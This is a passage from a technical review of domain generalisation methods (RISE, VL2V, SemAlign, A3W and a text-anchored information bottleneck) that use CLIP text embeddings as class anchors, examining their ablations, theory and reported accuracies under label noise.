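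They also replaced the text anchors with the average CLIP image vector of each class in the training domains, and accuracy fell to 58.2%. From this and similar tests they conclude that only labelled images from the test domain can beat text anchors. That conclusion is too strong, because a class average is a crude way to use image vectors. The linear probe that Lyou and colleagues list for the same CLIP model averages 80.1% on these four datasets without any images from the test domain.

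### How much of RISE's gain comes from text

Huang and colleagues added the parts of RISE one after another. With a ResNet-50 student, the average over the four datasets was:

| Training | Average accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.5% | |
| ERM and imitation of CLIP | 72.5% | +3.0 |
| ERM, imitation and the text terms (RISE) | 73.8% | +1.3 |

The text terms thus account for 1.3 of the 4.3 points, or about 30%. The rest comes from imitating CLIP's predictions.

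This division doesn't cleanly separate image from text, because CLIP's predictions already depend on the text anchors, and a student that imitates them learns something from the text. The extra text terms add 1.3 points for a student that already has this information. On TerraIncognita, Huang and colleagues used a fine-tuned teacher, so part of the gain there comes from the teacher's additional training. They didn't try random anchors, so the 1.3 points may not depend on the meaning of the text.

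The total gain also depends on the baseline. The table compares RISE with other ResNet-50 results. Addepalli and colleagues got the first row's result using SWAD, a form of weight averaging. Lyou and colleagues collected the rest.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM with weight averaging | 88.1 | 79.5 | 70.9 | 49.5 | 72.0 |
| MIRO | 85.4 | 79.0 | 70.5 | 50.4 | 71.3 |
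| RISE | 89.4 | 81.7 | 71.6 | 52.3 | 73.8 |
| VL2V | 86.7 | 79.2 | 74.4 | 53.5 | 73.5 |

RISE leads the first row by 1.8 points instead of 4.3. Its benefit also varies with the student. With DINOv2 as the student, Lyou and colleagues measured 69.7% for RISE and 80.1% for a simple linear probe. They tuned only RISE's learning rate in this test, so better settings might have narrowed the gap.

### VL2V: both encoders as targets

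Addepalli and colleagues designed VL2V (Vision-Language to Vision) for cases where a company sells access to a large model but keeps its weights secret. Customers can send in images and phrases and get embeddings back, which is enough to train a student model.

The loss has only two terms, with equal weight:

loss = −½ [ cos(z, t(k)) + cos(z, v) ]

Here t(k) is the anchor for "a photo of a …" with the correct class name, and v is the vector that CLIP's image encoder gives the same picture. Training has two stages, and a third step makes the predictions:

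1. Align: freeze the student and train only a linear layer that maps its features into CLIP's space.
2. Distill: freeze that layer and train the student with the same loss.
3. Predict: choose the class with the closest text anchor, with no further training.

Training the layer and the student together, instead of one after the other, lowered the four-dataset average from 79.5% to 73.2%. This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that a randomly initialized head distorts good features while it is being trained.

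Addepalli and colleagues then removed one term at a time. All the rows below use a ViT-B/16 student pretrained on ImageNet, with weight averaging.

| Training | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 90.3 | 80.3 | 83.2 | 50.1 | 76.0 |
| Imitation of CLIP's predictions | 91.5 | 80.5 | 82.7 | 48.4 | 75.8 |
| RISE | 93.5 | 83.7 | 83.5 | 52.6 | 78.3 |
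| VL2V, text term only | 90.9 | 79.8 | 83.2 | 47.0 | 75.2 |
| VL2V, image term only | 90.0 | 82.2 | 79.0 | 29.0 | 70.0 |
| VL2V, both terms | 94.9 | 81.9 | 85.7 | 55.4 | 79.5 |
| VL2V, then a trained classifier | 93.5 | 81.3 | 84.5 | 49.3 | 77.1 |

With the text term alone, the student scored 0.8 points below ordinary fine-tuning, which averaged 75.4% over three random seeds. The gap is probably noise, since the ablation used only one seed. Adding CLIP's image vectors to the text term raised the score by 4.3 points.

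The result may be weak partly because the text term pulls a feature towards the right anchor but doesn't push it away from the others. If the anchors for "dog" and "horse" have a cosine of 0.8, a feature halfway between them has a cosine of 0.95 with both. If a student put every dog and every horse there, the text term would already be near its minimum. The zero-shot loss in CLIPood avoids this problem because it compares the classes with each other.

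The image-only test never uses the labels, so its result isn't strong evidence against CLIP's image vectors. The student learns to copy CLIP's image encoder, then classifies with CLIP's anchors. It scores 70.0%, slightly below zero-shot CLIP's 73.7%, and has the same weakness on TerraIncognita. Together, the two ablations show that VL2V needs both the labels, which enter through the text term, and the information about individual pictures, which enters through the image term. They don't show whether images or text make the better target.

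The last row is better evidence for the anchors. After the normal training, Addepalli and colleagues trained the classifier weights further, starting from the text anchors. Accuracy rose from 92.7% to 93.1% in the training domains but fell by 2.4 points in the unseen domain. Starting from random weights gave nearly the same unseen-domain accuracy (77.3%). So keeping the anchors as the classifier helped, even though they weren't sufficient as training targets.

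The table also shows no gain from imitation over ordinary fine-tuning, whereas Huang and colleagues found that imitation supplied most of RISE's improvement on a ResNet-50. The temperature may explain the difference. Addepalli and colleagues describe a softmax over plain cosines and tried temperatures of 0.1, 1 and 10, while CLIP's own is about 0.01. If their code follows that description, then even at 0.1 the earlier dog picture gets target probabilities of 44% "dog", 32% "horse" and 24% "giraffe", which are too flat for a student to learn much from.

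Part of VL2V's benefit overlaps with that of weight averaging. Over five datasets including DomainNet, VL2V beat ordinary fine-tuning by 6.3 points without averaging (73.3% against 67.0%) and by 3.5 points with it (75.5% against 72.0%). The benefit also depends on the teacher. On the four smaller datasets, the student reached 77.1% with DeFILIP, a model trained on 15 million pictures, compared with 79.3% with CLIP in the same tests and 76.0% for ordinary fine-tuning.

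On a ResNet-50, VL2V and RISE tie at 68.3% over the five datasets. VL2V does better on OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, while RISE does better on PACS and VLCS. Both methods rely on CLIP's image encoder being a useful teacher. Lyou and colleagues later challenged this assumption with evidence that the encoder's guidance can hurt.

### SemAlign: anchors when most pictures have no label

RISE and VL2V need a label for every training picture. *SemAlign* (Fernando, Kailainathan and colleagues, 2026) uses text anchors when only five or ten pictures per class are labelled. Its student is a ResNet-18, which is smaller than the networks above.

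They start from FixMatch, an established method for learning from unlabelled pictures. FixMatch slightly changes a picture, for example by flipping it, and has the network predict the class. If the network's confidence is high enough, the prediction becomes a pseudo-label. FixMatch then heavily distorts the same picture and trains the network to predict the pseudo-label for the distorted version.

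This is harder with several domains, because a network that has seen a few labelled dogs may be confident about photos but not sketches, and so train mostly on photos. SemAlign tries to bring the features of the two domains closer together using text anchors averaged over a subset of the 80 templates. Unlike RISE, it doesn't need domain names.

The anchors are not completely fixed. A small network A adjusts them during training:

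t*(k) = 0.9 · t(k) + 0.1 · A(t(k))

The factor of 0.9 is a typical setting. Three terms then use the adjusted anchors:

- An alignment term compares two sets of class probabilities for the same picture, one from the student's classifier and one from the similarity of its feature to the anchors. It grows as they disagree, and applies only to pictures with a confident guess.
- A contrast term, 1 − s(guess) + the average s of the other classes, where s is the similarity to an anchor. It pulls the feature towards the anchor of the guessed class and away from the rest.
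- An orthogonality term pushes the anchors of different classes towards right angles, so that similar classes are easier to separate.

The anchors affect the pseudo-labels only indirectly, by changing the features on which the classifier bases its next guesses. If a sketch of a dog moves closer to the photos of dogs, the classifier is more likely to recognise it confidently enough for the guess to be used as a pseudo-label. But a confident wrong guess also pulls the picture towards the wrong anchor, and the text terms have no separate check against this.

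The PACS results suggest that SemAlign increases the number of usable pseudo-labels more than their accuracy. With ten labels per class, its pseudo-labels were on average 0.45 points less accurate than those of FBC-SA, the best earlier method on this measure. However, the share of the whole dataset with correct pseudo-labels that passed the confidence threshold was 5.25 points higher than for FBC-SA and 2.0 points higher than for StyleMatch, the next best method. Fernando and colleagues didn't measure this share without the text terms. Removing two other terms that also use uncertain pictures lowered it by 1.25 points, so the anchors are only one possible source of the improvement.

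For final accuracy, there is a proper ablation on PACS with ten labels per class:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FixMatch | 77.1% |
| With a stochastic classifier, extra output terms and new image distortions | 79.5% |
| And the alignment term | 80.8% |
| And the contrast term | 81.1% |
| And the orthogonality term | 81.8% |

The text terms add 2.3 of the 4.7 points gained. The full method's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.7 points over five trials, so the smaller steps in the table are uncertain. Fernando and colleagues also did not test random vectors in place of the text embeddings. That control is particularly relevant because the orthogonality term removes some of the similarity between class names and still raises accuracy. With seven classes as different as "guitar" and "elephant", well-separated targets might be enough to produce the gain.

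The largest gain over FixMatch was on DigitsDG, which contains handwritten digits, house numbers from street-view images and computer-generated digits. Accuracy rose from 64.5% to 74.2%, compared with 58.2% to 60.3% on OfficeHome. A digit's name carries little information about its appearance, so much of this gain may come from the image distortions, but the ablation covers only PACS. In a longer version of the paper, Fernando and colleagues report that the gain on PACS persists with more labels. With 50 per class, SemAlign scored 83.3% and FixMatch 78.7%. On VLCS with five labels per class, every method was unstable, and SemAlign scored 59.1% with a standard deviation of 14.7 points.

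### Wrong labels and rare groups

None of the three methods' papers deliberately adds label noise or reports worst-group accuracy. The closest substitute for worst-group accuracy is Addepalli and colleagues' breakdown by domain. For example, VL2V raised accuracy at one TerraIncognita camera from 37.8% to 44.8%, but these figures average over all the animals and backgrounds at that camera.

SemAlign trains on some wrong pseudo-labels, but these are the network's own mistakes and their number changes as it learns, so they are a poor substitute for a test with a known share of wrong labels.

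Judging by the losses, RISE's text terms would probably offer little protection against wrong labels. If someone labels a picture of a dog "horse", the cross-entropy and both text terms pull the student towards "horse". Only the imitation term pulls it back, because CLIP's prediction doesn't depend on the label.

In VL2V, the image term has that role, but its effect is weak. The dog picture from before has a cosine of 0.27 with "dog" and 0.24 with "horse", and the two anchors have a cosine of 0.8 with each other. If the picture is mislabelled "horse", the feature that minimises the loss lies halfway between the "horse" anchor and CLIP's image vector. Its cosine is 0.79 with "horse" and 0.68 with "dog", so a student that exactly fits this target repeats the error.

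## A3W: weighting training images by their closeness to a text anchor

RISE and VL2V pull every training image towards the anchor of its label, even if the label is wrong. A3W (Anchor Alignment and Adaptive Weighting) also does this, but gives less weight to images far from their anchor. Dai and colleagues designed it in 2025 for training sets that span several domains and contain wrong labels.

A3W's image network is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. A3W uses CLIP only for the text anchors and doesn't train the network to imitate CLIP's image encoder, so it should isolate the effect of the anchors better than RISE or VL2V.

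The method first appeared as a preprint. A later manuscript by Dai and colleagues, with more theory and ablations, is marked as under review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. It doesn't seem to have been accepted yet, and the project page, *A3W*, doesn't list a journal or conference.

### Why wrong labels favour a spurious cue

In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) give a mathematical reason for treating spurious correlations and label noise together. They study a linear classifier with far more weights than training pictures, so it can memorise any picture by its irrelevant details. The classifier can fit the training set perfectly by relying on either the bird or the background and memorising the exceptions. Gradient descent tends to find the solution with the smaller weights, and each memorised picture makes the weights larger.

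Suppose there are 1,000 pictures, and 950 of them show the bird on its usual background. If all the labels are correct, a classifier based on the bird has nothing to memorise, while one based on the background has to memorise 50 pictures. Now flip 25% of the labels at random. The bird classifier has to memorise the 250 wrong labels. The background classifier has to memorise about 275 pictures: a quarter of the 950 and three quarters of the 50. Its disadvantage has shrunk from 50 pictures to 25. In general, this disadvantage is

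n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)

where n is the number of training pictures, γ the share of them on which the cue matches the true class, and η the share of wrong labels.

Recognising the bird itself usually takes larger weights than recognising the background. Qiao and Low prove that if this difference exceeds the number of extra pictures the background classifier must memorise, multiplied by the increase in weights needed to memorise each one, the background classifier very probably has the smaller weights overall. A stronger cue or more label noise makes this more likely, and more training data makes it less likely.

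In Qiao and Low's experiments on real pictures, flipping 10% of the labels lowered the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from 86.7% to 61.4% on Waterbirds and from 88.1% to 63.1% on CelebA. The accuracies before flipping are far above those of Sagawa and colleagues because Qiao and Low used the group of every picture, even in ordinary training, and gave the four groups equal importance. GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy fell nearly as far on Waterbirds, from 84.9% to 61.9%.

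Resisting wrong labels doesn't always make a classifier more accurate. IRM and VREx memorised fewer wrong labels than ERM on coloured digits and were more accurate, but they rarely matched ERM's accuracy on photographs and drawings from several domains.

### The training procedure

A3W works like this:

1. Encode "a photo of a …" for each class with CLIP's text encoder and normalise the result. These anchors stay fixed.
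2. Warm up by training the network and an ordinary classifier with cross-entropy for the first 10% of the steps.
3. Map each picture's feature f into the space of the anchors with a linear layer, or projection. Every class has its own projection, and a picture with label k goes through Pₖ. Its closeness to the anchor is c = cos(Pₖf, tₖ).
4. Turn the closeness values in a batch into weights with the softmax formula given earlier, wᵢ = exp(s · cᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(s · cⱼ).
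5. Update the network and the classifier with the loss below.
6. Update the projections with the same loss, but only once in every 10% of the steps.
7. Keep a running average of the network's parameters and use the averaged network for predictions.

The loss in steps 5 and 6 is

loss = Σᵢ wᵢ · (cross-entropyᵢ − λ · cᵢ)

Each weight therefore applies to both the classification loss and the alignment loss. At test time, the ordinary classifier makes the prediction, so the model needs neither the anchors nor the projections.

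Dai and colleagues compute the weights from a copy of the cosines, presumably so that training can't adjust the weights directly. Otherwise the network could lower its loss by moving difficult images away from their anchors, which would reduce those images' weights.

The alignment term is small at λ = 0.1, the value that gave the highest accuracy. Turning a feature from perpendicular to its anchor to pointing exactly at it lowers an image's loss by only 0.1, as much as raising the classifier's probability for the label from 90% to 99.5%. Dai and colleagues report that the cosine did much better than L2 distance, but they give no figures.

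Step 6 is unclear. Dai and colleagues write that they update the projections rarely, to avoid overfitting, which would mean about ten updates in 5,000 steps. But their pseudocode also includes "layers" among the parts it updates in all the other steps.

The difference matters because a freely trained projection can satisfy the alignment loss by itself. The final features of a ResNet-50 are never negative, so Pₖ could add up a picture's features and multiply the sum by tₖ. The result would point exactly at the anchor for every picture, regardless of what it showed or whether its label was correct. All the weights would be equal, and the alignment loss would no longer affect the image features. Updating Pₖ less often makes this outcome unlikely.

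The separate projections also limit how much the text's meaning matters. The loss compares a picture only with the anchor of its own label, through a projection that no other class uses, so it doesn't depend on whether "dog" is closer to "horse" than to "guitar". If another vector replaced the anchor for "dog", a rotated version of the dog projection would give exactly the same cosines for every picture.

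As Dai and colleagues describe the method, the meaning of the class names can influence training only through the projections' starting values. They use the anchors to set these values but don't explain how. The later manuscript reports much lower scores with random or shuffled anchors, which is hard to explain from the loss alone.

Using one projection per class also adds many weights. With 512-entry anchors, the projections for OfficeHome's 65 classes contain about 68 million, more than twice as many as the ResNet-50 itself. Dai and colleagues put the extra running time at about 10% on their datasets but expect problems with hundreds or thousands of classes. They suggest that, in such cases, related classes such as "tiger" and "lion" could share a projection.

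### How few pictures count

Dai and colleagues call s the temperature, but unlike CLIP's temperature, it multiplies the cosines, so a higher s makes the weights more unequal. The table shows the weights of three images with cosines of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2.

| s | Cosine 0.8 | Cosine 0.6 | Cosine 0.2 | Effective number of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.035 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 1.3 |
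| 15 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 1.1 |

The last column is 1/Σw², a standard measure of how many equally weighted pictures would give an equally stable average. It is 3 if the three weights are equal and 1 if one picture has all the weight.

At s = 10, which gave the highest accuracy in Dai and colleagues' tests, the picture with a cosine of 0.2 has almost no influence, which is desirable if its label is wrong. But the picture at 0.6, which may well have the right label, counts only about a seventh as much as the one at 0.8.

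In a larger batch, the loss of information is less extreme but still considerable. For example, a batch of 32 pictures might contain four with a cosine of 0.8, twenty with 0.6, and eight mislabelled ones with 0.2. The mislabelled pictures together get 0.3% of the weight instead of 25%. The four best-aligned pictures get 59%, and the effective number of pictures falls from 32 to about 10, even though 24 of the labels are correct.

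Accuracy dropped sharply when Dai and colleagues raised s from 10 to 15. They conclude that the weighting had become too selective and was discarding useful images.

The softmax compares all the pictures in a batch regardless of style, so the pictures given low weight may also come mostly from one domain. If correctly labelled photos have cosines around 0.8 and correctly labelled sketches around 0.6, each photo counts 7.4 times as much as a sketch. The network then trains mainly on photos, which could make it worse at an unseen style.

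*Noise-Aware Generalization* (2026) describes this problem in existing methods for noisy labels, which often overfit to the domains that are easiest to learn because they mistake domain shift for label noise. It proposes DL4ND, which uses each picture's domain to detect wrong labels, because mislabelled pictures that look normal within their own domain often stand out more when compared across domains. A3W doesn't use domain labels in this way, and Dai and colleagues don't report how much weight each domain receives.

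### Gaps in the theory

Dai and colleagues support the weighting with a theorem. They argue that if s is large enough, the weights concentrate on correctly labelled pictures, so training approximates training on clean data. Their proof relies on the claim that a wrongly labelled picture tends to lie further from its label's anchor.

This is plausible early in training but fails once the network has memorised the wrong labels. A picture of a dog labelled "horse" might then have a cosine of 0.8 with the "horse" anchor, while a correctly labelled but unusual horse has 0.6. The mislabelled dog would get 7.4 times the weight of the horse, and a larger s would increase the imbalance.

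This is a real possibility because, when Dai and colleagues trained a network on noisy labels, the share of wrong labels it reproduced rose steadily during training. A3W slows this rise by giving poorly aligned images little weight, but its warm-up phase trains on all labels equally, and its alignment loss pulls each mislabelled image towards the wrong anchor. The outcome probably depends on how many wrong labels the network has learned when the weighting begins.

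Qiao and Low point out that a pretrained network needs fewer training steps and so has less time to memorise. They saw relatively little memorisation on Waterbirds even with ordinary training. The theorem could therefore be roughly right for short training runs, but the proof doesn't establish this.

A very large s would give almost all the weight to the single best-aligned picture in each batch. Even if every correct label had a higher cosine than every wrong one, this would not be the same as learning from all the clean pictures. The sharp drop in accuracy at s = 15 illustrates the problem.

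Dai and colleagues also claim in a lemma that the alignment loss keeps features close to their anchors, which would discourage features based on spurious cues. They assume that the gradient of the alignment loss never exceeds some number γ (here unrelated to the strength of a cue), and infer from this that the features can't be far from the anchors.

The inference doesn't work, because a gradient measures how quickly the loss changes, not how large the loss is. For a projected feature of length 1 at an angle θ to its anchor, the gradient has size sin θ, which is 0 both when the feature points at the anchor and when it points directly away from it. Since sin θ is never more than 1, every network meets the condition with γ = 1, including one whose features are unrelated to the anchors.

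A bound on the loss itself would achieve what the lemma is meant to. For example, if the cosine is at least 0.9 for every image, every projected feature lies within 26 degrees of its anchor. But this bound would not rule out reliance on spurious cues, since a network can also produce features close to the anchor by detecting the background.

In the later manuscript, Dai and colleagues add an upper limit on the error in an unseen domain. It is the sum of four terms:

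- the weighted training error
- the distance between the weighted training features and the features in the new domain
- the lowest total error that any one classifier could reach on the clean training data and the new domain together
- a sampling error that grows as the effective number of pictures shrinks

Formulas of this type apply to many ways of weighting the data, including ones that don't use text. The limit would favour A3W only if the anchors reduced the distance between the training features and the new ones. Dai and colleagues infer this reduction from the lemma, so the inference has the same gap. They also predict that A3W reduces the distance in practice, but their main experiments don't measure it. The experiments do include two-dimensional plots in which A3W's classes form tighter clusters than those of other methods.

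In the formula, giving most of the weight to the easiest images lowers the weighted training error almost automatically but raises the sampling error, because fewer images contribute.

### Accuracy with 10% and 25% wrong labels

Dai and colleagues tested A3W on five datasets with symmetric noise in 10% or 25% of the training labels. They held out each domain in turn for testing and trained every model for 5,000 steps. For most datasets this took 240 runs (four test domains × 20 combinations of settings × three repetitions).

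Dai and colleagues took the baseline scores for PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome from Qiao and Low. The other two datasets were DomainNet, reduced from 345 classes to 15, and SVIRO, which contains 25,000 computer-generated images of car back seats. SVIRO has seven classes, such as "infant car seat" and "child in convertible car seat". Each domain is a different car, and the experiments used four of the ten.

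Dai and colleagues could no longer obtain TerraIncognita in the form Qiao and Low had used, so they replaced it with SVIRO. This removed a difficult case for text anchors, since zero-shot CLIP classifies only about a third of TerraIncognita's images correctly.

In the table, the first number is accuracy at 10% noise and the second at 25%. URM (uniform risk minimisation), a baseline that appears only in the later manuscript, encourages the network to spread its final features evenly.

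| Dataset | ERM | Mixup | URM | A3W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 82.0 / 74.5 | 83.6 / 75.2 | 80.1 / 72.1 | 85.2 / 82.1 |
| VLCS | 75.0 / 71.9 | 75.5 / 71.9 | 75.3 / 70.2 | 78.5 / 76.1 |
| OfficeHome | 62.2 / 54.9 | 63.9 / 57.5 | 63.8 / 58.1 | 68.2 / 65.2 |
| SVIRO | 80.8 / 77.9 | 84.1 / 83.3 | 79.2 / 83.6 | 94.8 / 93.9 |
| DomainNet, 15 classes | 70.8 / 65.0 | 69.2 / 67.9 | 71.9 / 66.1 | 76.1 / 73.9 |

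A3W has the highest score in every row. At 25% noise, it scores an average of 7.1 points higher than Mixup and 9.4 higher than ERM. GroupDRO, IRM and VREx also score lower than A3W on all five datasets.

The drop from the first score to the second measures robustness to wrong labels better than the scores themselves do. On PACS, A3W drops 3.1 points with the additional noise, compared with 7.5 for ERM and 8.4 for Mixup. On OfficeHome, A3W drops 3.0 points, compared with 7.3 for ERM and 6.4 for Mixup. A3W's smaller drops are consistent with it filtering out wrong labels.

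On SVIRO, by contrast, Mixup loses 0.8 points and A3W loses 0.9 as label noise rises. On DomainNet, the losses are 1.3 and 2.2 points. A3W's large lead over Mixup on these datasets is already present at 10% noise and doesn't grow, so it probably has little to do with wrong labels. Dai and colleagues don't report scores with clean labels, which would show how much of the lead exists without noise.

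Some of the baselines are also unstable. IRM scored 38.9% on DomainNet at 10% noise, with an uncertainty of 19.8 points. URM's accuracy on SVIRO was 4.4 points higher with more wrong labels. Dai and colleagues suggest that noise can sometimes act as a regulariser by stopping a network from fitting irrelevant details. That may be true, but the same result could occur if the settings suited one test better than the other.

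### What remains without the anchors

If text anchors were the main reason for A3W's lead, removing them should lower its accuracy to about Mixup's level. In separate tests, Dai and colleagues removed the anchor alignment and made the weights equal. The table gives the results at 25% noise, with Mixup's scores from the main comparison.

| Training | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | SVIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
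| Mixup | 75.2 | 71.9 | 57.5 | 83.3 |
| A3W without anchor alignment | 80.7 | 75.5 | 65.1 | 91.7 |
| A3W with equal weights | 79.7 | 74.2 | 64.7 | 93.6 |
| A3W | 82.1 | 76.1 | 65.2 | 93.9 |

A3W keeps most of its lead over Mixup when either the anchor alignment or the unequal weighting is removed. Averaged over the four datasets, the lead is 7.4 points for the full method, 6.3 without the alignment, and 6.1 with equal weights. Removing the alignment reduces the lead from 6.9 to 5.5 points on PACS, but on OfficeHome the alignment adds only 0.1 points to a lead of 7.7.

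Dai and colleagues attribute A3W's large gain on SVIRO to the dataset's descriptive class names, which give the text encoder more information than single words such as "dog". But A3W leads Mixup by 10.6 points on this dataset, and removing the alignment lowers accuracy by only 2.2. The descriptive names could therefore explain at most a small part of the gain, unless the weights still benefited from them.

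It is unclear whether Dai and colleagues removed the anchors completely. The weights in step 4 depend on the anchors, so removing only the alignment term from the loss would leave the anchors in use. In a poster about the method, they write that the network without anchors has to rely "solely on internal cues", which suggests that they removed them completely. In that case they would have needed another way to compute the weights, which they don't describe.

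If the weights did still use the anchors, they may not have helped much. Without the alignment term, nothing in training would move the features towards the anchors, so the cosines would depend largely on the starting values of the projections and would be a poor guide to which labels are wrong.

The test with equal weights is easier to interpret. In it, weighting adds 2.4 points on PACS and 1.9 on VLCS, but only 0.5 on OfficeHome and 0.3 on SVIRO. Weighting therefore contributes about as much as alignment, and each accounts for much less than the full lead over Mixup.

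No version of the ablation removes both parts at once, so we can't tell how well ordinary training does with the rest of A3W's setup, including the averaged network. Dai and colleagues write that the averaging adds some stability but is not solely responsible for the gains, though they don't give scores without it.

### Scores that do not fit together

The ablation also includes DomainNet, where the full method scored 86.5%, but 73.9% in the main results at the same noise level. Even at 10% noise, the main score is only 76.1%. The other four datasets have identical scores in both places, so the DomainNet ablation probably used different classes or settings. The small drops within it, to 85.5% without the alignment and 85.8% with equal weights, may still be informative, but its scores can't be compared with those of Mixup or ERM.

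The results for asymmetric noise have a similar problem. In the later manuscript, Dai and colleagues changed some PACS labels to a fixed class that people might confuse with the right one, such as "dog" to "horse". They compared A3W only with Mixup, the strongest of the earlier baselines.

| Share of wrong labels | Mixup | A3W |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.8% | 96.5% |
| 20% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| 30% | 78.7% | 90.3% |

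A3W loses 6.2 points between the lowest and the highest noise level, while Mixup loses 16.1, but two odd results may make this weaker evidence for A3W than it first appears. Both methods score about 11 points higher at 10% asymmetric noise than at 10% symmetric noise. And with 30% of the labels wrong, A3W is more accurate than ordinary training with clean labels was in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's tests (85.7%).

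Asymmetric noise is usually harder to handle because the errors form a pattern that a network can learn. The high scores may come from a single easy domain instead of the average of four. Photos are the easiest domain in PACS, and scores around 95% are normal for them even with noisy labels. But the manuscript describes the measure the same way as in the main tests. Mixup's results are also odd, since its score falls 14.8 points from 10% to 20% noise but only 1.3 points from 20% to 30%. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is weak evidence for robustness to confusable labels.

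The analysis of noise contains a smaller discrepancy. Dai and colleagues write that accuracy falls by 0.2 between the two noise levels for A3W, and by 0.427 to 0.527 for the other methods. These figures have no unit and don't match the falls in the main results, whether read as percentage points or as fractions.

### Comparisons with CLIP and with a method that uses no text

None of the baselines uses CLIP, so the comparison can't show whether A3W makes good use of it. Even at the lower noise level, A3W scores 4 to 14 points below zero-shot CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome. This isn't a fair test of the training method, because CLIP's image encoder is a different network with far more pretraining. But anyone who has CLIP's text encoder can usually get the image encoder too, and wrong training labels don't affect the zero-shot classifier because it doesn't train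 on them.

RISE and VL2V would be fairer comparisons, since both can train the same ResNet-50. One could also adapt a method for CLIP itself, such as *TANGO* (2026), which uses text anchors both to classify images and to check the given labels.

A method without any text provides a more direct comparison. Lu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization*, used the same type of network and the same 25% noise. Wang Lu is also the corresponding author of the A3W preprint. Their method, SEPL, starts from a network that has already been through training and leaves it unchanged. It then works as follows:

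1. Train a small classifier on the features at each of six points inside the network.
2. Combine their predictions with those of the original network, using estimates of how often each classifier confuses one class with another.
3. Keep the labels of the pictures with the most confident combined predictions, and treat the rest as unlabelled.
4. Retrain the small classifiers on both sets, and repeat.

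SEPL is based on the idea that early layers are less accurate but less affected by wrong labels. It can be added to any trained network, and Lu and Wang got their best results by combining it with ERM++, an improved version of ordinary training.

| Method | Scores from | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Qiao and Low | 74.5 | 71.9 | 54.9 |
| A3W | Dai and colleagues | 82.1 | 76.1 | 65.2 |
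| ERM | Lu and Wang | 76.7 | 77.4 | 60.7 |
| ERM++ | Lu and Wang | 82.4 | 77.6 | 66.3 |
| ERM++ with SEPL | Lu and Wang | 83.7 | 78.7 | 67.5 |

ERM++ alone scores slightly higher than A3W on all three datasets, although it uses no text anchors and does not treat wrong labels specially. Adding SEPL to ERM++ increases the difference to between 1.6 and 2.6 points.

The two sets of experiments are not fully comparable. Ordinary training (ERM) scored 5.5 points higher on VLCS and 5.8 higher on OfficeHome in Lu and Wang's tests than in Qiao and Low's. Lu and Wang also chose their settings on held-out training data, while Dai and colleagues used images from the test domain, which usually raises scores. A3W gains more over its own ERM baseline than ERM++ with SEPL gains over its own (7.6 points against 7.0 on PACS, and 10.3 against 6.8 on OfficeHome). But A3W's gain would probably shrink if its weak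 baseline had better training settings.

### Rare groups and wrong labels look alike

Dai and colleagues cite spurious cues as one reason for A3W, but all their tests measure average accuracy in an unseen domain. They reused Qiao and Low's scores for domain shift but not those for Waterbirds and CelebA, where 10% label noise had done the most damage.

It is hard to predict how A3W would do on them. GroupDRO gives more weight to the group where the classifier does worst, and A3W can do the opposite. For example, the classifier may do worst on waterbirds in a forest, but A3W would give those images less weight if they lie far from their text anchor.

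In the earlier example with 10% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, mislabelled landbirds outnumber real waterbirds on land by about seven to one. If the features after the warm-up mostly reflect the background, both groups lie far from the "waterbird" anchor. A3W would then remove nearly all of the mislabelled landbirds, but also nearly all of the real waterbirds on land, which could help train the network to ignore the forest background.

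The result would be better if the warm-up had taught the network to recognise the birds themselves. The real waterbirds would then be closer to the anchor than the mislabelled landbirds, and the weights could separate them.

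## The text-anchored information bottleneck

A3W gives little weight to a picture that lies far from its text anchor. The text-anchored information bottleneck, which Lyou and colleagues introduced in July 2026, instead pulls outlying pictures towards the rest of their class. Unlike RISE and VL2V, it uses no teacher. Lyou and colleagues argue that CLIP's image encoder passes on backgrounds and styles along with the class, so their only outside guidance is a fixed text anchor for each class. The method can train a ResNet-50, CLIP's own image encoder or almost any other network.

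### What a feature reveals beyond the class

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. PACS, for example, has four domains. If they were equally common, identifying a picture's domain would take two yes-or-no questions, or 2 bits. The mutual information between a feature vector and the domain would then be 2 bits if the vector always revealed the domain, and zero if the two were independent.

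Write X for the picture, Y for its class and Z for the feature vector. The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 2000, looks for a Z with as much information as possible about Y and as little as possible about X. Because the network computes Z from the picture alone, the information about the picture has two parts:

I(Z; X) = I(Z; Y) + I(Z; X | Y)

The last term, the conditional mutual information, measures how much the feature reveals about the picture once the class is known. Suppose the seven classes of PACS were also equally common, and a feature revealed only the class and the domain. It would contain 2.8 bits about the class and 2 bits about the domain. The ordinary bottleneck penalises all 4.8 bits and rewards the 2.8 separately. The conditional version, which Lyou and colleagues use, penalises only the 2 bits about the domain.

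Information bottlenecks had already appeared in domain generalisation. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (Li et al., 2022) used one without text and beat 13 baselines by an average of 0.9% on seven datasets. Earlier bottleneck methods usually encode each image as a Gaussian distribution and pull it towards one standard distribution shared by all classes. Lyou and colleagues instead give each class its own target distribution, centred on its text anchor.

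### From the bottleneck to three losses

Computing the conditional information exactly is impractical, so training lowers an approximation. This requires a guess, q(z | k), at how the features of class k are distributed. A feature that is unlikely under this guess gets a high loss, −log q(z | k). Lyou and colleagues use the von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a bell curve for vectors of length 1:

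q(z | k) = C · exp(κ · t(k) · z)

Here t(k) is the text anchor, κ sets how tightly the features should gather around it, and C is a constant. Taking the logarithm leaves −κ · t(k) · z plus a constant. Now let m(k) be the average of the normalised feature vectors of class k in a batch. Apart from the constants, the loss for the class is

−t(k) · m(k) = −‖m(k)‖ · cos(t(k), m(k))

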